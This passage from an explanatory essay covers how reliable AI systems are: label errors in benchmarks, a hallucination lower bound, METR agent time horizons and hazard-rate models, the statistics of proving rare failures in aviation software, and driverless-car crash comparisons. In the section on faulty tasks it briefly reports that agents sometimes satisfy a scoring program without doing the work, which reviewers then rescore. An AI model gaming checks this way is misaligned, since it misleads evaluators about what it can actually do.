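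One of their early models read each digit separately and another read the whole code at once. The whole-code model made fewer errors at almost any level of manual checking, partly because the software could not always separate the digits cleanly. It also met the accuracy target on held-out codes from a 2% sample of the census. When the researchers ran it on the rest of the census, it assigned some common occupations too often and more than half of the rarer ones too seldom. They had no answer key for the full census, and noticed the problem only because they compared each code's frequency in the results with its frequency in the sample.

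## Language models and agents: errors on easy and repeated tasks, 2022 to 2026

Developers tend to stop reporting a test once language models get 90 to 95% of its questions right. They usually attribute the remaining errors to bad questions, and the test drops out of use before anyone checks how many are the models' own. By early 2025, for example, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and some developers had stopped publishing results for it.

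### Errors left after cleaning

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, sampled 3,662 questions from 15 older tests on subjects including arithmetic, logic, reading comprehension and photographs. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected mistakes in the answer key and removed 662 questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One word problem, for example, began with ten cattle stalls but then divided the cows among twenty stalls. More than half of the removed questions came from a single test about photographs.

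About 5% of GSM8K questions were faulty, roughly the share that leading models appeared to get wrong. On most of the 15 tests, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures, so the developers' assumption was largely right.

But real errors remained. On most of the cleaned tests, no model available in January 2025 got every question right. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most models answered the pen instead of the coffee. Some errors were also systematic. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Someone whose work consists of such questions would see a much higher error rate from these models than their average.

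Like the review of ImageNet mistakes by Vasudevan and colleagues, the cleaning would miss a wrong key if every model's answer matched it, because nobody inspected those questions. The samples are also small, and even a perfect score on 200 questions can't rule out a 1% error rate.

Newer and harder tests also contain wrong reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from this set. The reference answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible, so a physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%.

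### Easy questions that models had failed

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

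Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a question family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, so they sometimes failed at tasks they were able to do.

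Most or all of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, rather than from a separate weakness. If a model gets 97% of answers right and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. People would score lower under this rule too. Someone who gets 1% of easy questions wrong would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much looser standard than a measured human error rate.

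The exam is a good way to find weaknesses, but it overstates how often models err on easy questions in general, because its questions were chosen for the failures they produced. It includes an original question only if at least one of five models, all available by mid-2026, failed it at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers found the failure absurd. A question that models fail 10% of the time would pass the first test 88% of the time, and one that they fail 1% of the time would pass it only 18% of the time.

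Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that accuracy on counting stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as models' overall scores rose. If people can count the objects, this plateau is due to the models rather than the pictures, as was the plateau in conversational speech recognition before 2011.

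### A theoretical floor and a way under it

Some researchers have argued that language models must make a certain number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which compares producing true statements with recognising them.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| the number in each. Mix the two kinds half and half, drawing the valid ones from the training data and the false ones evenly from E. Then use the model as a sorter, accepting a statement if the model would produce it with probability above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. If the sorter is wrong on a share m of the mixture, the share of false statements among those the model produces is at least

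2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training data. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements appear in the training data.

The proof covers the sorter's two kinds of mistake. When the sorter accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with probability above 1/|E|, which adds directly to the model's errors. When the sorter rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. A model that matches its training data overall must assign the missing probability to other statements below the threshold. The valid statements there can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to false ones.

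Suppose a model knows nothing about a stranger but always names a date when asked for that person's birthday. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects everything and is wrong half the time. The model matches the data on this measure, so δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

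The inequality holds even if the training data contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on the design of the network. It assumes that every statement is clearly valid or clearly false. It is informative only when δ is small, which the initial training on text encourages.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, because that answer counts as valid. Such a model puts nearly all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the training data, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. The inequality therefore limits models that imitate their training text, but not a system that answers from a checked list of facts and declines everything else.

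Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then lose one point on average, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

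This is selective prediction, which leaves some questions unanswered. That may be acceptable when the question is a stranger's birthday, but it would be a poor choice for counting the coffee mugs in a picture, where the answer is visible and a person could give it.

An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines error differently. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in that theory is anything that could appear in the kind of documents the model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by stating a truth that Wikipedia leaves out. Such results count novel true statements as errors along with false ones, so they don't set a minimum rate of false statements.

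### A thousand steps in a row

An agent may take hundreds or thousands of steps to finish a task. If each step independently succeeds with probability 99.9%, the probability that all steps in a 1,000-step task succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This is the same calculation that gave a larger error rate for whole ZIP codes than for single digits.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
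|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | close to 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take at the same overall success rate, so an improvement from 0.1% to 0.05% can matter a great deal for long tasks. For single decisions, as in the Freedom to Tinker model, each halving is worth only half as much to users as the one before.

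Real agents don't fit this model because they can correct mistakes. A programmer who makes an error in one line usually finds it when the program fails to run, and an agent can do the same. If an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step corrects nine in ten of its errors, only 0.01% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Agents can also repeat their mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 runs by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat unsuccessful actions, while the later model was much better at adapting after a mistake. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback on whether an action had worked. An agent has to notice an error to correct it, so it may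 do well on software with automatic tests but much worse on a task without them.

An agent's average error rate per step is of little use for predicting whether it will complete long tasks unless one also knows how its errors cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100 and gets 10% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no errors on the other 99. Its average error rate is 0.1% per step, yet it completes 99% of tasks, however long they are. Running it again on the task it misunderstood may not help.

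### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, researchers fit a curve that relates the probability of success to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons are in human time, and the agent itself usually takes much less.

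Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5 fits this pattern. Its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR results quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Both horizons had been growing at nearly the same pace, doubling about every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

The 50% horizon then grew quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working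 week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If the old ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours.

That ratio is uncertain because it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling choices that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to one model, a fivefold gap would shrink to less than twofold.

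The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. A slight improvement could therefore extend an agent's 80% horizon across most of that range, while extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require a much larger improvement.

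High scores on these tasks don't carry over directly to ordinary jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when evaluators judged the results as a whole instead of running automatic checks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

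### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for extending these results to higher success rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. A longer task has more steps, and any of them can end the attempt. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

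S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. For GPT-5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above the 25 minutes METR reported.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can change with task length:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord changed his mind, and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He gives k as about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With these values, a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short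 ones.

The value of k makes a large difference at high success rates. The two formulas give these figures for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve. Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

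Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes the more basic objection that a falling curve across many tasks can't show that the failure rate falls during any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, so that an agent's chance of still being on course halves every hour, and half are easy, so that it halves every ten hours. The failure rate is constant within each task. But across all tasks, 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, while only 7% of those still on course after ten hours fail in the next hour, because by then almost all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks.

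Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If the failure rate is constant and the runs are independent, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at an otherwise similar task twice as long. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in both of two runs should then be half its 50% horizon for a single run. A falling failure rate would make that length less than half the horizon, and a rising one would make it more than half.

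Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls. In an older release of the data, the evidence suggests a rising failure rate for the five leading models. In a newer release, that result disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks whose human times METR had measured. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the time horizon when an agent must complete a task four times out of four. This horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single success, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

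A rising failure rate could mean that errors compound as an agent works. It could also mean that the time a task takes humans is only a rough measure of its difficulty for agents, so that agents can't do some tasks and reliably do others. Zhao's method can't distinguish these explanations without testing the same task at several lengths.

There is good evidence that an agent's chance of success differs from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third, it would complete a randomly chosen task four times out of four about 35% of the time. An agent with an even chance on every task would do so only 6% of the time. Retries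 would also help GPT-5 less, since four attempts would produce at least one success on about 65% of the tasks, compared with 94% for the agent with even chances.

An agent's record on similar tasks would therefore be more useful than its average for deciding which tasks to give it. An agent used only for jobs it has already completed many times could fail much less often than its 50% horizon suggests.

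None of these measurements shows a plateau. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%. If the ratios between horizons at different success rates stay fixed and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months assuming a constant failure rate, or in about three years assuming a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

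### Why nobody has measured the 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues could not measure even a 95% one with confidence. One obstacle is that METR has only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so any narrow range of lengths contains only a few dozen. Thirty tasks can't reliably distinguish a 99% success rate from a 98% one, because an agent with either rate would probably fail none of them.

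Faulty tasks are a more persistent problem. A task may have missing files, unclear instructions or a scoring program that rejects correct work. If 2% of tasks at every length are impossible for such reasons, a flawless agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon. This is label noise again, and it matters far more at 99% than at 50%, because a few broken tasks barely change the result when half of all attempts fail but can account for most of the failures when only one attempt in 100 should fail.

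METR runs each agent six times on every task, but repetition doesn't correct for broken tasks, because an agent will fail a broken task all six times. Scores can also be too high when an agent finds a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, so METR's reviewers look for such cases and rescore them.

Vendrow and colleagues could check a word problem in minutes, but an expert checking a failed eight-hour task may have to repeat much of the work. METR says that measuring 99% reliability would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The human completion times for long tasks are also poorly supported. In its January 2026 release, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

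The human baseline needs as much work. METR asks its experts to finish as quickly as possible and calculates task lengths from their successful attempts. This is a reasonable way to measure how long a task takes, but people who work quickly make avoidable mistakes, as the transcribers in Microsoft's speech experiment did. To find out whether 99% is above or below human level, METR would have to ask experts to keep checking their work until they were sure, then count how often they still failed.

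## Proving that failures are rare: safety-critical systems since 1993

METR cannot yet measure a 99% success rate for AI agents. Civil aviation engineers have a far harder target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish such a low failure rate for complex software. Their reasoning also applies to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules written by a programmer.

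### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

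p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can rule out a rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

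A perfect score on a test of 10,000 items is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.03%, even if the answer key has no errors. At that rate, a system making ten decisions a second would make about 11 mistakes an hour.

For the aviation target, the rule requires about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The same arithmetic determines how many miles are needed to test driverless cars. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that the aviation target is not excessive. Even when a critical system meets it, there is about a 10% chance that the system will fail at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many such systems. The 10% figure implies that the whole fleet flies about 100 million hours, so even if every aircraft retired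 without a failure, the fleet would have supplied only about a thirtieth of the failure-free hours required.

### The case against testing alone

Software doesn't wear out, so it may seem odd to give it a failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain that a faulty program fails when particular inputs arrive, and that inputs arrive unpredictably. If each input triggers a failure with probability p, and the program handles K inputs an hour, it fails within t hours with probability

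1 − (1 − p)^(Kt),

which is close to Ktp when the result is small.

Their main example is a control system that receives ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^(−15) per input. A system that just met the requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

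Systems that act rarely are easier to test because engineers can run years' worth of inputs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for one failure if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

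This helps with an emergency shutdown system but not with flight controls. The table's figures are also optimistic, because slower systems usually do more computation per input and somebody has to check each answer.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could measure how reliability improves as they remove bugs and extend the trend, much like extending an error curve. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was fixed to 0.00077 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs they examined, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

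Real debugging records have the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also say that some large systems plateau after a long history of fixes, because the next fix is as likely to introduce a fault as to remove one.

Their own calculation starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them as evidence comes in. For someone who knows nothing in advance about a program's failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

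t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another ten is about 99%, but the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but most of the confidence would then come from those beliefs. In one example, an observer who wants to believe in a median life of a million hours after testing for 1,000 must more or less believe in it before the test starts.

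In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that other researchers had wrongly credited them with claiming that testing has a fixed limit. They acknowledged that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and the automatic scoring is right. They judged that their basic message still held, and that requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

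### Evidence from outside the test

One way engineers supplement testing is redundancy. Three teams can each write a program for the same task, and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only if at least two programs are wrong on the same input. If each program independently has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of failing on an input, the chance of a joint failure is about 3p², or three in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the programs' failures are not independent, the chance of system failure in any one hour could be as high as 1%.

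It is hard to defend the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that separate versions do bring some benefit, but the size of that benefit is disputed.

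Learned systems can share mistakes in the same way. The four MNIST systems that Keysers compared all misread the same eight digits on a single test, so a vote among them would not have prevented any of those eight errors. If their errors had been independent, all four would have misread the same digit less than once in 50,000 tests of that size.

Formal proof avoids the need for billions of trials because a mathematical argument can cover every possible input. It requires a precise statement of what the software should do, and Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that it is practical only for systems designed with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain errors, and that even a correct proof concerns a formal description of the world that may itself be wrong. Learned systems often lack such a description. For example, nobody can write down exactly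 which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers may be able to prove that slight changes in brightness won't alter a network's answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating proofs and careful development as evidence that a program might contain no faults. Having no faults is plausible for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system. The approach doesn't help with an image classifier whose measured error rate is 0.1%, because it is already known to make mistakes.

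Earlier success with similar products is also weaker evidence than it appears. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. But when targets are very strict, engineers seldom know whether the earlier products met them. For learned systems, earlier products may also be less similar than they seem, because new training data can change a model's behaviour even if the developers keep the same design and procedure.

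*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use what they already know, partly because different priors meant to express no opinion can give conflicting results. After n trials without a failure, two common ones give expected failure rates of about 1/n and 1/(2n). But that factor of two is small compared with the gap between a feasible test and a billion hours, so better statistics cannot replace the missing evidence.

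Restricting the operating conditions reduces the variety of inputs a system has to handle. An aircraft system might be approved only for certain altitudes, weather and sensor settings. This works well if the equipment can easily check that those conditions hold. It works less well for a learned vision system that is safe except when something unfamiliar appears, because recognising unfamiliar things is another difficult classification task with its own error rate.

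Monitoring in service can reveal gradual changes, such as a degrading camera or a new type of aircraft appearing in the images, but the first warning of a very rare failure may be an accident. Updating the system also weakens the evidence already collected. The only way Littlewood and Strigini could see to be confident that a fix had introduced no new fault was to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original problem.

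### What aviation regulators accept from machine learning

Aviation authorities have long known that testing cannot show that software meets the billion-hour target. The software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in 1993 set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. It relied instead on good development practice and documentation. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

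Machine learning also makes it harder to rely on good practice. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that certifiers normally trace each line of code to a written requirement and check that tests exercise all of the code. The weights in a neural network do not correspond to individual requirements. Almost any input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

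Aviation software has assurance levels that depend on how much harm a failure could do, with A the strictest. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude machine learning from levels A and B, and will accept only models trained on labelled examples before installation. The first version of a joint European and American standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, will cover only levels C and D because the drafters could not agree on guidance for A and B. They had scheduled it for mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

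The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is level D and only gives advice, so the project is a useful trial of the procedure but provides little evidence on whether a network could control an aircraft. The FAA has also criticised the draft standard for focusing too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the finished product. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar complaint about ordinary aviation software.

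EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Its expectations of applicants include evidence of performance within a declared operating domain, tests in abnormal conditions, and a plan for detecting changes in the data after deployment (EASA, 2026). It also wants developers to quantify how well a model generalises to new cases. Mathematical guarantees of generalisation usually assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training data, so they do not cover distribution shift.

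### From recognition curves to safety

Decades of falling error rates are still evidence that learned systems will improve. The plateau in conversational speech recognition ended with a better acoustic model. Anyone who declares a permanent limit for today's vision systems or agents could be as wrong as those who declared one for speech.

The best error rates in image recognition still fall far short of aviation's requirements. Suppose a vision system examines ten images a second with an error rate of 0.09%, the best figure on MNIST. It would make about 32 errors an hour. To stay below one catastrophe per billion hours, no more than one in 32 billion of those errors could lead to a catastrophe. Real systems don't need a perfect classifier, because they combine many images before they act and most mistakes are harmless. But engineers would still have to show that the rest of the system catches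 nearly every dangerous error.

Extrapolating past trends gives no useful date for reaching an error rate of one in a billion. Getting there from 0.09% takes about 20 halvings. The record error rate on MNIST halved about three times in 25 years, and at that pace 20 halvings would take about 165 years. The length of task that AI agents can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. If each doubling reflected a halving of the error rate per step, and the trend continued, 20 halvings would take only six years. The faster trend is more relevant to current AI, but nobody has measured it near such low error rates.

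Even if the faster forecast is right, somebody would have to confirm the result. Modern computers can run three billion images through a classifier without much difficulty, but it would be hard to collect that many fresh, representative images with correct labels. If 0.15% of the labels were doubtful, as in MNIST, that would be about 4.5 million labels, and a handful of genuine failures would be impossible to find among them.

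An average error rate also hides failures in rare situations. Suppose a system always fails in a situation that arises once in 100,000 cases. A test of 10,000 random cases has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, and the failures add only 0.001 percentage points to the true error rate. If the system makes ten decisions a second, it meets the situation about every three hours. If that situation is a child lying in the road, the average error rate is the wrong measure. A better test would deliberately include many examples of each dangerous situation, though it would cover only the situations that somebody had thought of.

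Distribution shift weakens the inference further. After the mismatch between training and test digits in the 1992 competition, LeCun and colleagues advised developers to train recognisers on the kind of data they would meet in use. That advice suits ordinary conditions, but a safety-critical system must also cope with conditions its developers have never recorded.

The recognition histories therefore support a forecast that average error will keep falling, and they are good reason to doubt claims of a permanent plateau. But they are very weak evidence that any particular system is safe enough to control an aircraft.

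### Declining cases and falling back

A system can fail less often than the model inside it if the model declines uncertain cases, as digit recognisers did, and someone or something more reliable takes over. Let d be the share of cases the model declines, a its error rate on the cases it answers, and h the error rate of the people who handle the rest. The failure rate of the whole arrangement is

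(1 − d)a + dh.

In the earlier example of selective prediction, declining 100 of 1,000 cases cut a model's errors from 20 to five. If people make five errors on the declined cases, the total is ten, or 1%, which is half the model's error rate when it handles every case. If they make more than 15, handing over those cases produces more errors than leaving them to the model.

This could easily happen with medical images. Participants in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) were wrong about 21% of the time by the radiologist standard and 40% by the original labels. At those rates, people would make 21 or 40 mistakes on the 100 declined cases, bringing the total to 26 or 45, compared with the model's original 20. Specialists might do much better than the study's participants, but the cases a model declines are also likely to be harder than average. A hospital would need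 to measure its own staff's error rate on declined cases before claiming that the fallback made patients safer.

Human fallback also takes time and money. A service that handles a million cases a day and declines 1% of them needs people for 10,000 cases. Patients may wait longer for a result. EASA warns that operators can trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a clear alert, the ability to override the system, and enough time to recover.

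People who review only the cases a model is unsure about can't correct the errors it makes confidently. If a model errs on one case in 1,000 and is confident in a tenth of those errors, one case in 10,000 goes wrong without anyone looking at it. To reduce that to one in a billion, the model could be confident in only one of every million errors. Proving that its confidence scores are this reliable would require about as much evidence as proving a one-in-a-billion failure rate directly.

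An automatic fallback can act faster than a person, and engineers can make it much simpler than the main system. A train that detects a fault can usually stop, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying. Operators who experience too many unnecessary stops may start to ignore or disable the warnings.

If a learned controller fails once in 1,000 demanding situations, and a separate protection system misses one in 10,000 of those failures, both fail together once in ten million situations, assuming their failures are independent. If fog makes both fail in one situation in a million, the joint failure rate is at least ten times the calculated rate. Separate sensors and different methods can reduce this risk, but engineers have to look for shared causes of failure instead of just multiplying the two rates.

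This design helps because no single part needs a failure rate too low to prove. British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite in 1993 did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and a simple protection system could complete such a test. The need for such a system will grow if people are no longer there to take over. Draft guidance published in June extends to operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

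## Driverless cars and the human crash rate, 2016 to 2026

Researchers can compare driverless cars with people doing the same job on the same streets, because Americans drive trillions of miles a year and the police record millions of crashes. Engineers who test flight software have almost no human failures to compare it with. By June 2026 Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over that distance. In November California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways.

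### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes this figure from the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

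At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, and some of their comparisons required hundreds of billions of miles.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended RAND's calculation as a straightforward use of classical statistics. The calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, but robotaxi companies keep updating their software and entering new cities. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, but mostly in ordinary service rather than in tests before release.

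### Fatal mistakes and ordinary mistakes

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) used the US road death rate to explain why driverless cars had lagged behind other uses of deep learning. Google's project was then 13 years old and still not operating on a large scale. Vance argued that benchmarks reward good average performance, whereas a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile and one person dies per 100 million miles, drivers make a fatal mistake about once in 10 billion decisions. The best systems on MNIST get about one digit in 1,000 wrong. Vance's example of an unusually reliable language model failed about three times in 100,000, or about 300,000 times the rate of fatal mistakes by drivers.

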